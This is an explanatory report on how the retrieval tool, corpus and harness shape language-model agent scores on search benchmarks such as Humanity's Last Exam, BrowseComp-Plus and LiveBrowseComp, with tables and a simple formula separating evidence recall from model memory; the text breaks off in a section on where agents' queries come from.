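# Local Document Retrieval and Web Search in Agent Benchmarks: How the Search Tool Changes the Score

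## What a retrieval tool is and how it can distort a benchmark score

An agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the results, and then either calls the tool again or answers. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and publish each agent's score, the percentage of questions it gets right. When the questions require looking things up, the score depends on both the model and its retrieval tool, which is whatever the agent calls to get documents. The retrieval tool includes the collection of documents, the method that ranks them, and the format of the results. A strong model with a poor search engine can fail a question that a weaker model answers with a good one, but published scores are usually listed under the model's name alone.

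The trade magazine R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 64.5% "with tools" on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, meant to be hard even for specialists and to resist a quick web search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, gives some idea of what "with tools" covers. That model could search the web, fetch pages, run code and call its tools from inside programs. Anthropic capped the run at one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and had another model check every transcript for answers taken from such sites. But Anthropic does not name the search provider or say how it ranks pages or how much of each page the search results show, so anyone repeating the test would have to guess these details.

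The token budget also varies. An online summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam* says an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could use up to three million tokens, with compaction (a shortening of the agent's running record) every 50,000. Fable 5.1 could use a third as many, without compaction. These budgets are part of the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, turn limits and error handling. The set of questions can differ too. In its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, Zoom complains that other leaderboards mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part, where agents generally do better.

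R&D World took the exam scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents. The table's last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |

Mythos 5 beats Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools and trails it by 0.2 with them. The scores alone don't show why. The newer model may be slightly worse at searching, it may have had a smaller budget, the search provider may have changed something between the two tests, or the 0.2-point difference may be noise.

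### One question, from query to answer

Suppose an agent is asked how many patients dropped out of the placebo group in a 1998 trial of a migraine drug. The model can't answer from its training, so the agent sends a query with the drug's name and a few words about the trial. The retrieval tool compares the query with its corpus, the collection of documents it can return, and sends back a list ranked by its retriever. Some retrievers match words. BM25, an old formula that is still widely used, does this and gives rare words more weight. Other retrievers use an embedding model, which turns the query and each document into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings.

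The search returns ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a line or two of text from the page). The trial report is fourth, and its snippet gives the number of patients who enrolled but not how many left. The agent fetches the page, but the publisher's site returns only the abstract because the full article is for subscribers. The agent searches again, finds a review article with a table of dropouts from a dozen trials, and answers with the number given there.

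Suppose the same agent instead searches a corpus of complete trial reports on the evaluator's own computer, using a retriever that returns whole paragraphs. The first search may well return the paragraph about dropouts. The task is now much easier for the same model. This is a tool swap, an experiment that changes the retrieval tool and holds the model and the rest of the harness fixed. Even a clean swap can change four things, and a single score does not show which of them mattered.

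The most obvious way a retrieval tool can affect a score is through which documents it can return. If no page in the corpus gives the dropout figure, the agent can't find it, however well it searches. Evaluators can also remove documents deliberately, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1. Its blocklist has several dozen entries, including page archives, Google's translation proxy and the search page of the code-hosting site GitHub. The blocklist is meant to prevent search-time contamination, in which the agent finds the benchmark's questions or answers online during the test. This is a real risk, since Zoom notes that search engines have indexed copies of the exam. But blocking a whole site also removes any legitimate evidence on it, so agents tested with different blocklists search slightly different sets of documents.

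Ranking matters because agents read search results from the top. If the trial report had ranked fortieth instead of fourth, the agent would probably never have seen it, even though it was in the corpus.

Retrieval tools also differ in how much text they return with each result. A two-line snippet gives the agent very little information for deciding which pages to open, and opening each page takes another step. Returning whole documents avoids that guesswork but uses up the token budget faster, and the relevant sentence may be deep inside forty pages of text.

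Finally, the harness limits how many calls the agent may make. With a single search and a single fetch, the agent in the example would have stopped at the abstract. Extra effort has a large effect on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. R&D World lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a group of agents. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent, which is 3.7 points above Opus 4.8 as a single agent but slightly below Opus 4.8 as a group. The same model gained 4.2 points from a change in setup, though this doesn't measure the effect of search calls alone, because a group differs from a single agent in other ways too.

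### Local retrieval and generic web search

Local retrieval searches a fixed corpus that the evaluator holds, often one chosen for a single field. The evaluator can inspect the corpus, check that it contains the evidence a task requires, and get the same results for the same query a year later. Generic web search covers the open web through a commercial service that does not disclose its index or ranking. It offers far more documents and newer ones, but the operator may change the index or ranking at any time without notice.

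Local retrieval is not necessarily better or fairer than web search. An evaluator who builds a corpus around the benchmark's answers gives the agent far fewer documents to search than any real user faces. A high score on that corpus shows that the agent can find and use evidence under favourable conditions, but it may be weak evidence of how an agent would perform with only the open web. Similarly, a low score on the open web may not predict how well an agent would work once a law firm has connected it to its own database.

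Vertical search, as Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026) call it in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, lies between the two. It applies the methods of web search to an index that holds only certain documents. Google's search tools for patents and academic papers work this way. Verberne et al. consider such tools good enough for a scientist who wants a quick overview of a narrow area, but far short of what professional searchers need.

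A patent examiner looking for prior art (earlier publications that would show an invention is not new) or a lawyer looking for earlier cases may spend several hours to several days on one search, and missing a document can have legal consequences. Such searches often use Boolean queries, which combine terms with AND, OR and NOT, so the searcher knows exactly why a document is or is not in the results. In medicine, missing a trial can lead researchers conducting a systematic review, a study that pools all the research on a treatment, to the wrong conclusion about whether the treatment works. These researchers must also publish their Boolean queries with the review so that others can repeat the search, which is hardly possible with a ranking that nobody outside the search company can inspect. Some of the documents these professionals need are in restricted databases or on internal networks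 rather than on the open web.

Search needs also differ among these specialist fields. Verberne and colleagues describe surveys in which legal researchers, recruiters, patent professionals and health information specialists all preferred Boolean queries and were lukewarm about ranking by relevance. But legal researchers and recruiters cared more about precision (few irrelevant results), while patent professionals and health information specialists cared more about recall (few relevant documents missed). A tool that helps an agent find one known court case could therefore work badly for a patent search, where the agent needs to find every relevant document.

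### Mixing up the model and the tool

Suppose system A runs model 1 with tool 1, system B runs model 2 with tool 2, and A scores higher. The tool is a confound because it differs between the systems along with the model and could explain the gap by itself. The gap combines the effect of the model, the effect of the tool and any interaction between them. An interaction exists when changing the tool helps one model more than the other.

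Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, apply this reasoning to the harness as a whole, of which the retrieval tool is one part. They treat every benchmark score as the joint product of a model and a harness, and split the variation in scores across many such pairs into three parts:

variance of scores = model part + harness part + interaction part

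On this account, a ranking reflects the models themselves only where the interaction between model and harness is small compared with the model's own effect on the score. Otherwise, the ranking may hold under one harness and fail under another. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, adding a search helper called WarpGrep raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They read this as a visible interaction, which is doubtful because a gain that is almost the same for every model is an effect of the tool alone. Such a gain could reverse the order only if the models were nearly tied or if just one of them had the helper. The example still shows that a search tool can change a score by about as much as a routine model upgrade.

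### A simple model of the score

A short formula shows where the interaction comes from in search benchmarks:

S = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Here S is the agent's score and r is the chance that the tool returns enough evidence to answer a question. The agent's accuracy is a when it has that evidence and b when it does not. Without the evidence, the agent relies on its parametric memory, which is what the model can recall from training, and on whatever it can work out or guess.

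Take an invented agent with a = 0.9, so that it answers nine questions in ten correctly once the evidence is in front of it. Let local retrieval surface the evidence for 80% of the questions (r = 0.8) and web search for 50% (r = 0.5). If the model remembers almost nothing useful, with b = 0.05, the scores are:

- local retrieval: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73
- web search: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

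The gap is 25.5 points. If the model instead has a strong memory for this subject, with b = 0.6, and nothing else changes, local retrieval gives 0.84 and web search 0.75, so the gap is 9 points. The web tool still misses half the questions, but the model now answers most of those from memory. In general, the gap equals the difference in r multiplied by (a − b), so it shrinks to zero as b approaches a. An evaluator who swapped the tools, saw a small change and concluded that the tools were about equally good could be badly wrong.

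The four scores also show what happens to a confounded comparison.

| | Web search (r = 0.5) | Local retrieval (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak memory (b = 0.05) | 47.5% | 73% |
| Strong memory (b = 0.6) | 75% | 84% |

Suppose system A is the strong-memory model with local retrieval, system B is the weak-memory model with web search, and A leads by 36.5 points. The share of this gap attributed to the tool depends on whether we change the tool or the model first. If we start from B and change the tool first, the tool adds 25.5 points and the model adds another 11. If we change the model first, the model adds 27.5 points and the tool adds only 9. Both calculations are correct because the tool's effect depends on which model uses it, so there is no single right way to divide the gap between model and tool. Someone who has seen only the scores of A and B cannot make either calculation.

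A confound can also reverse a ranking. If r for web search falls to 0.4, the strong-memory model scores 72% with web search. The weak-memory model still scores 73% with local retrieval and ranks higher, although it would lose by a wide margin if both models used the same tool, whether local retrieval or web search.

The published scores on Humanity's Last Exam are roughly consistent with this formula. It puts the gain from the tool at r(a − b), which should shrink as memory improves, and in the table of four models the gain falls from 10.8 points to 5.5 as the score without tools rises. If the agents always answered correctly once they had the evidence (a = 1), those gains would put r between roughly 0.13 and 0.18, which is low, as one would expect for questions chosen to resist quick searching. A lower a would mean a higher r, and we cannot work out a and r separately from the scores with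 and without tools. This is also not a clean test, because the tools included code execution for at least some of the models, the budgets differed, and the table covers only four models from two companies.

The formula assumes that a and b do not depend on the tool, but they often do. A tool that returns the right paragraph raises a compared with one that returns a whole report, because the evidence is easier to use. When a search fails, one tool may return nothing relevant while another returns a convincing page about the wrong trial, which can push b below what the model would have scored without the tool. The questions that a tool misses may also be the obscure ones that the model is least likely to remember. The model also affects r because it writes the queries, so a model that searches well gets more from the same index.

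An evaluator can measure each term separately, at least roughly. Evidence recall, the share of the known supporting documents that the agent's searches returned, estimates r. Oracle retrieval gives the agent the documents known to support the answer, which sets r to 1, so the resulting score estimates a. The easiest estimate of b is the closed-book score, which is the score with every retrieval tool removed. A closer estimate comes from evidence-blocked search, in which search works normally but the evaluator has removed the supporting documents from the corpus. The two estimates of b can differ because an agent that searched and found only near misses may answer differently from one that never searched.

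## BrowseComp-Plus: the same questions with different retrievers

Measuring evidence recall or running oracle retrieval requires a list of the documents that support each answer, and questions about the open web usually don't have one. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides this list for 830 questions from an existing web-search benchmark. Its fixed corpus contains the supporting pages and many misleading ones, and agents are less likely to run into leaked answers there than on the open web. The paper tests the same models on the same questions with different retrievers.

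### Building the corpus

The questions come from BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short, easily checked answers. One asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is a piece about bread. None of these clues narrows the search much, so an agent has to find candidates with one clue and test them against the others. On the BrowseComp-Plus project page, Chen and colleagues say a question like this could take a person more than two hours with a search engine.

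BrowseComp supplies answers but not the pages that support them. Chen and colleagues therefore gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and told it to search the web for evidence. For every clue, o3 had to list a web address and the relevant passage. It produced nothing usable for 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download at least one of the listed pages. Some of those addresses were made up.

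Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passages that justified each clue and decided whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. When the evidence fell short, they searched the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They also rejected questions that had more than one valid answer or depended on distances from Google Maps. The 830 questions that passed have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. The students labelled documents that contain the answer itself as "gold", and there are an average of 2.9 of these per question.

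A corpus of about 5,000 evidence documents would be very easy to search, so Chen and colleagues added distractors, which share words and topics with a question but mostly don't help to answer it. To find them, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, such as which publications mention cultural traditions, and sent these to a Google search service that returned up to 100 results for each. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents averaging about 5,200 words.

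In the main experiments, each search returned five documents, and the agent saw only the first 512 tokens of each. Although this removes much of the text, at least one gold document gives the answer within its first 512 tokens for 86.5% of the questions.

### What a better retriever was worth

Chen and colleagues compared BM25 with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. All the models in the table date from 2025. Evidence recall is averaged over questions.

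| Model | No search (%) | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding (%) | Evidence recall, BM25 (%) | Evidence recall, Qwen3-Embedding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 79.0 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 16.4 | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 23.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 | 22.8 | 35.3 |

Switching the retriever from BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding added 14.2 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled the scores of GPT-4.1 and Opus 4. Switching the model from o3 to GPT-5 added only 6.6 points with either retriever. As a result, o3 with Qwen3-Embedding beats GPT-5 with BM25 by 7.6 points, and a leaderboard that listed those two scores by model name alone would rank the weaker model higher. The retriever doesn't always matter more than the model, though. GPT-5 with BM25 still beats GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-Embedding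 by 20 points.

With the better retriever, GPT-5 also made 21.7 searches per question instead of 23.2, and the cost of running it on all 830 questions fell from $400 to $361.

Without an agent, the gap between the two retrievers is much wider. When Chen and colleagues used the full text of each question as a single query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents and Qwen3-Embedding's contained 14.5%. GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 because it wrote its own queries and ran more than twenty searches. GPT-4.1 stopped after about ten and found 16.4%. So evidence recall depends on both the model and the retriever, even on a fixed corpus.

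Some of BM25's deficit may also come from its settings. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study on this corpus in which a well-configured BM25 supported strong agents once it retrieved enough results. Better ranking can also improve on Qwen3-Embedding's results. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 47.1% when Chen and colleagues had a second model re-sort the top 20.

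GPT-5 scored 59.9% with the Google Search API, between its scores with the two local retrievers and 10 points below its score with Qwen3-Embedding. Google searched the whole web, while Qwen3-Embedding ranked about 100,000 documents that included everything the agent needed. The corpus and the ranking method both differed, so the gap can't be attributed to either one. Chen and colleagues give the Google score only for reference.

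GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly with oracle retrieval, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. Annotators checked the 6.5% it missed with oracle retrieval and confirmed that the documents supported the answers, so those failures were reasoning errors. Most of GPT-4.1's difficulty with these questions is therefore in finding the evidence and distinguishing it from other material. Oracle retrieval removes both problems because it supplies the evidence and leaves out misleading pages.

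### A ranking that depends on the retriever

Gemini 2.5 Pro outscores GPT-4.1 with BM25 (19.0% to 14.6%) but trails it with Qwen3-Embedding (28.7% to 35.4%). The gaps amount to 37 and 56 of the 830 questions. Both are more than twice the standard error for two independent samples of that size, so chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain either.

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the same pattern as GPT-4.1. It scores higher than Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash with BM25, but lower than all three with Qwen3-Embedding.

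Switching from BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding raised GPT-4.1's score by 20.8 points and Gemini's by 9.6, which illustrates the interaction that Zhang and colleagues describe. Evidence recall explains part of the difference. Gemini found more of the evidence than GPT-4.1 with BM25 (22.8% against 16.4%), even though it made about three fewer searches per question, and slightly less with Qwen3-Embedding (35.3% against 36.9%). Perhaps Gemini is better at choosing keywords, which matter less with an embedding model. But recall can't explain all of the difference. GPT-4.1 scored nearly 7 points higher than Gemini with Qwen3-Embedding although the two found almost the same share of the evidence, so it must have made better use of what it found.

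The better choice of model depends on the retriever. In this comparison, a company whose own search matches keywords would have reason to prefer Gemini, and a company with a good embedding index would have reason to prefer GPT-4.1.

### Checking the formula

The GPT-4.1 results make it possible to test the formula S = r·a + (1 − r)·b. Solving it for r, the chance that the tool returns enough evidence, gives:

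r = (S − b) / (a − b)

Oracle retrieval puts a at 93.5%, and the closed-book score puts b at 3.9%. The two search scores then imply:

- BM25: (14.6 − 3.9) / (93.5 − 3.9) = 12%
- Qwen3-Embedding: (35.4 − 3.9) / (93.5 − 3.9) = 35%

The measured evidence recall was 16% and 37%. The simple formula matches these figures well, but partly by luck, because r and evidence recall are different quantities. If each question has six evidence documents, an agent has 50% recall whether it finds three for every question or all six for half the questions and none for the rest. In the first case it may be unable to answer anything, while in the second it can answer half the questions. But a single gold document may be enough for an agent that is willing to guess, even if it never checks the other clues. Recall also counts a document as found when the useful passage comes after the 512-token cut and the agent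 never saw it.

The error can go in either direction. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Chen and colleagues report an oracle score of 83.3% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model that is separate from the Qwen3 retriever. With that score, the formula implies an r of 3% with BM25 and 11% with Qwen3-Embedding. The measured recall was 3% and 8%, so with Qwen3-Embedding the model answered more questions than its recall would suggest.

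The closed-book score may also be the wrong value for b. GPT-5 has no oracle score, but if we use GPT-4.1's 93.5% with GPT-5's closed-book score of 26.2%, the formula gives r values of 44% and 65%, far below the measured 62% and 79%. Setting b to zero gives 60% and 75%, which is much closer. Perhaps a model that half remembers an answer can search for it by name and find the supporting pages. Its search would then succeed on most of the questions it could answer from memory, and memory would add little when the search failed. This is a guess from averages. The next section describes evidence-blocked search on the same corpus, which tests it much more directly.

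Another problem is that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues suspect this because the two models answered more of the questions without searching than the other models, which answered very few.

### The same corpus through a different interface

Even with the corpus and retriever fixed, evaluators have to decide how the agent accesses the text. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a second tool that opens a whole document, and its score with Qwen3-Embedding rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The model opened fewer than two documents per question. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.3 points from the same tool, which it used about once every four questions.

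Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the retriever in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. In their method, direct corpus interaction, the corpus is a set of ordinary files that the agent searches from a command line. Its main tool is grep, a program that prints the lines containing a given piece of text. The agent can chain commands, for example to list the files that mention West Bengal, keep those that also mention bread, and print a few lines around each match. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, replacing Qwen3-Embedding with direct corpus interaction raised accuracy on the 830 questions from 69.0% to 80.0% and cut the cost from $1,440 to $1,016.

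The comparison changed the software running the agent as well as the search tool. The terminal agent ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, while the retrieval agent ran in the standard BrowseComp-Plus pipeline. Li and colleagues also ran a closer comparison on 100 of the questions, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano and a minimal harness for the terminal agent.

| Search tool | Accuracy (%) | Tool calls per question |
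|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32 | 19 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 45 | 18 |
| grep and file reading only | 61 | 19 |
| Full command line | 73 | 35 |

With only grep and file reading, the agent scored 16 points higher than with embedding search, using about the same number of calls. Only the terminal agents had a routine that trimmed old results from their record. But an agent with the full command line scored 72% without that routine, so trimming can't explain much of the gain.

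The terminal agent did better even though it surfaced fewer of the gold documents, an average of 28% compared with 57% for the agent with Qwen3-Embedding. The two were nearly equal at surfacing at least one gold document, with the terminal agent doing so for 70% of the questions and the embedding agent for 74%. Li and colleagues conclude that terminal search mainly helps an agent use documents it has already reached. The runs with Sonnet 4.6 support this conclusion. The terminal agent answered 176 questions that the retrieval agent missed, and the retrieval agent had seen at least one gold document for 142 of them. Some of the terminal agent's advantage may simply come from reading past the first 512 tokens of a document, which also helped GPT-4.1 when it had the document reader.

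An embedding model can still help an agent that searches with terminal commands. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), an embedding model ranks the documents, grep searches them in that order, and the embedding model picks the most promising matches to show the agent. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4 mini scored 55% with embedding search alone, 78% with unguided terminal search and 84% with the combination.

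Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent scores on BrowseComp-Plus in *CORE*. They ran GPT-5.4 in three harnesses over one shared index. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in Tongyi DeepResearch, 91.5% in OpenResearcher and 94.9% in their own harness, CORE. These scores are far above the 2025 results, and the best is slightly above GPT-4.1's score when it was given all the evidence.

Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenResearcher also used the same ranking method, so the 6.8-point difference between them comes from the rest of the harness. GPT-5.4 searched 4.5 times per question with Tongyi DeepResearch, which returned about 26,000 tokens per search, and 12.1 times with OpenResearcher, which returned about 3,700. CORE also returned short snippets, but it re-sorted the results with a second model, so its additional 3.5 points reflect changes to both the harness and the ranking.

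### Objections to the corpus

Chen and colleagues built the corpus around the answers, which makes it far easier to search than the web. To see whether this affected their conclusions, they added general educational pages from FineWeb-Edu until the corpus had 9,771,311 documents. That is about 98 times the original size, though they call it "roughly 10 times larger" in the 2025 preprint. They tested two open models on the enlarged corpus: Qwen3-32B and Search-R1-32B, the second of which was trained to use search.

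| Model | Retriever | Original corpus (%) | Enlarged corpus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Embedding | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Search-R1-32B | BM25 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1-32B | Qwen3-Embedding | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Chen and colleagues take this as support for the smaller corpus because the better retriever stays ahead. But its lead for Qwen3-32B shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.7 on the larger corpus, so the original corpus may exaggerate how much the retriever matters. The test is also weak evidence about strong agents, because both models search fewer than two times per question and get about nine in ten questions wrong even on the original corpus. Pages from a general collection are also less likely to look like the right answer than pages Google returned for parts of the question.

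Chen and colleagues think BM25 improved when the corpus grew because the larger corpus gave it better estimates of how rare each word is. This is plausible because words from the questions are unusually common in a corpus collected by searching for them. Adding unrelated pages makes those words rarer, so they count for more in the ranking.

Terminal search loses much more accuracy as the corpus grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the corpus to 200,000 documents, their Claude Code agent lost 13.6 points on a sample of 100 questions, and its tool calls rose from 39 to 87 per question. At 400,000 documents, its accuracy fell to 37.5%, and it ran out of calls on 20 of the questions. An evaluator who saw only the results at 100,000 documents would pick terminal search, which could be the wrong choice for a larger collection. Guidance from an embedding model seems to prevent most of this loss.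 In *A New Role for Relevance*, the combined method's accuracy falls only from 84% to 79% when the corpus grows to a million documents.

Using o3 to propose evidence is another possible source of bias. Pages that o3 finds easily may be over-represented, which could favour o3 and perhaps other OpenAI models. The annotators replaced many of its documents but did not start from scratch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, which can't be measured from the published scores. It is less of a worry when comparing retrievers, because the model stays the same. Using o3 also affected which questions survived. The whole process removed 436 of the original 1,266, many of them because o3 and then the annotators couldn't assemble the evidence even though they knew the answer. The remaining 830 are probably easier to search for than BrowseComp as a whole.

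Finally, some unlabeled documents in the corpus surely support an answer, because nobody has checked all 100,195 documents against all 830 questions. The missing labels make evidence recall less reliable, though they don't directly affect accuracy, which depends only on the final answer. They may also be one reason why Qwen3-32B answered more questions than its recall implied. The problem is worse on the enlarged corpus, where Chen and colleagues had to count every added page as irrelevant.

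### Moving the questions to ClimbMix

A stronger test is to look for the same answers in a corpus that someone else built for another purpose. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did this with ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia built for training language models, about 5,500 times the size of the BrowseComp-Plus corpus. AI agents broke each question into separate facts and searched ClimbMix for documents supporting each one. Other agents then looked for errors and rival answers, and one of the researchers reviewed the results.

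Only 57 of the 830 questions passed in the first release, in August 2026. The October release has 80, of which 43 have altered wording, clues or answers. ClimbMix may lack the evidence for the others, or the agents may have failed to find it. A general collection can leave most of a benchmark without verified support, which is why Chen and colleagues built their corpus around the answers. The new version also has a selection bias, because the agents searched with BM25 and questions whose evidence is hard to find by matching words were more likely to drop out.

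Vuong and colleagues ran their three harnesses on the August version. GPT-5.4 scored 50.9% with Tongyi DeepResearch, 56.1% with OpenResearcher and 68.4% with CORE. The best of these scores is 26.5 points below its score on BrowseComp-Plus, but the questions changed along with the corpus. The spread between harnesses grew from 10.2 points to 17.5, though 17.5 points is only ten of the 57 questions.

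Evidence recall is nearly useless as an estimate of r on this corpus. GPT-5.4 with CORE answered 68.4% of the questions but retrieved only 20.4% of the labelled documents. The August version has about 117 labelled documents per question, but many repeat the same facts, and an agent needs only one source for each fact. For the October version, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore also measured the share of a question's separate facts for which the agent retrieved at least one supporting document. This share is much closer to what r is supposed to mean. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the 80 questions and retrieved only 12.1% of the labelled documents, but it found support for 75.5% of the facts.

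Sol also answered 52.5% of the questions without search, while Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 16.3%. Search added 32.5 points for Sol and only 11.2 for Gemma, although by the formula the model with the weaker memory should gain more from the same tool. The difference is in r, since Gemma found support for only 31.4% of the facts with the same retriever and corpus. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues can't tell whether Sol had memorised the questions or knew enough about the subjects to work out the answers.

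## LiveBrowseComp: what agents do from memory when search fails

GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the BrowseComp-Plus questions with no search tool. The formula S = r·a + (1 − r)·b accounts for such knowledge through b, the agent's accuracy when its search fails to find the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) suggests that a model may not be able to answer after a failed search everything it can answer without search. The paper tests agents without tools, then with a search tool whose corpus no longer contains the evidence, and traces where the agents' queries came from. It then introduces new questions about events too recent for the models to know.

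### Answering without tools

Six models answered questions without any tools on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese-language counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam, and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Each model had four attempts at each question, and the question counted as correct if at least one attempt was right (pass@4). Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%.

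Pass@4 counts a question as correct if any of four attempts is correct, so it can overstate how well a model does on a single attempt. A model with a 12% chance of being right on each independent attempt would score about 40%, while a model that gave the same answers every time would score no higher than on a single attempt. Single-attempt accuracy behind the 38.9% average could therefore be anywhere from about 12% to 38.9%. The difference can be large in practice. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), the search agent Search-R1 was given 3,321 training questions whose supporting documents were missing from its corpus, and it answered 1,697 correctly at least once but only 831 correctly on every attempt.

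The closed-book prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* also told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) estimates that a model would get about 3% of that paper's own questions right by pure chance, because some have only two possible answers. Most BrowseComp answers are names or titles, so lucky guesses should matter less there.

MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, 44.5%, and gained 28.5 points from tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 20.4% closed-book and gained 49.4 points. This fits the formula, since search has less to add when a model can answer more from memory. But DeepSeek did the closed-book run with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have lowered that score.

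The LiveBrowseComp paper attributes the closed-book scores largely to broad knowledge and argues that leaked questions can't fully explain them. MiniMax's result makes that hard to accept without more evidence, because MiniMax has the fewest parameters of the open models in the study, 230 billion against DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion. If knowledge were the main cause, the larger models would be expected to recall more. Training on BrowseComp questions could also explain MiniMax's score.

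### Searching with the evidence removed

For the second test, the researchers removed from the BrowseComp-Plus corpus every document labelled as evidence. The agents could search as usual with Qwen3-Embedding, but only irrelevant and misleading documents remained.

| Model | Closed-book, pass@4 (%) | Evidence blocked, pass@4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
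| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a search tool that couldn't help than with no tool. The researchers conclude that agents use memory to form a guess and search mainly to confirm it. When the search doesn't confirm a correct guess, the agents move towards wrong answers instead of keeping it. The researchers call this intrinsic knowledge dependence.

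One problem with the comparison is that the two columns may not cover the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's closed-book score is 20.4% in one place and 22.5% in another, and the paper labels similar closed-book scores sometimes as BrowseComp and sometimes as BrowseComp-Plus, which has only 830 of the original 1,266 questions. For MiniMax, at least, a difference in questions can't explain the whole drop. A score of 44.5% on all 1,266 questions would be about 563 correct answers. Even if those included all 436 questions missing from BrowseComp-Plus, MiniMax would still have answered 127 of the other 830 correctly, or 15%, which is nearly twice its blocked score. The missing questions were probably harder than average, so the true figure is likely to be much higher.

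The two tests also used different prompts. The closed-book prompt asked for a guess, while the default search prompt told agents to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent that followed these instructions would guess in the first test and hold back in the second, even if it remembered the same things in both. Measuring the effect of search alone would have required the same instructions about guessing in both tests.

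The remaining documents were also unusually misleading. Chen and colleagues had chosen them as distractors, so many of them match some of a question's clues. An agent that retrieves such pages may do worse than one that retrieves nothing. The 6.2% average is therefore specific to this corpus and retriever. The distractors don't make the test unrealistic, because a web search that misses the right page often returns similar ones.

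Finally, abandoning a guess can be the right decision. Suppose an agent thinks its recalled answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the answer is right, its searches will find support 80% of the time, and if it is wrong, they will find apparent support 5% of the time. After the searches find nothing, the chance that the answer is right is:

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 12%

Whether an agent with a 12% chance of being right should answer depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) gives a rule for a test where a correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. The agent should answer only if its probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.2 the threshold is 17%, so the agent should abstain. BrowseComp scoring has no penalty for errors (λ = 0), so any guess is worth submitting and the blocked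 test counts a sensible refusal as a failure.

*LiveBrowseComp* doesn't report how many of the blocked failures were refusals rather than wrong answers. The proportion of refusals could be large. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a web-search agent that failed on 63 BrowseComp-Plus questions. In 33 cases it said it couldn't find an answer, and in most of the others it settled on an answer that matched only some of the clues.

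### Where the queries come from

The third test traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. This share rose above 60% in later rounds.

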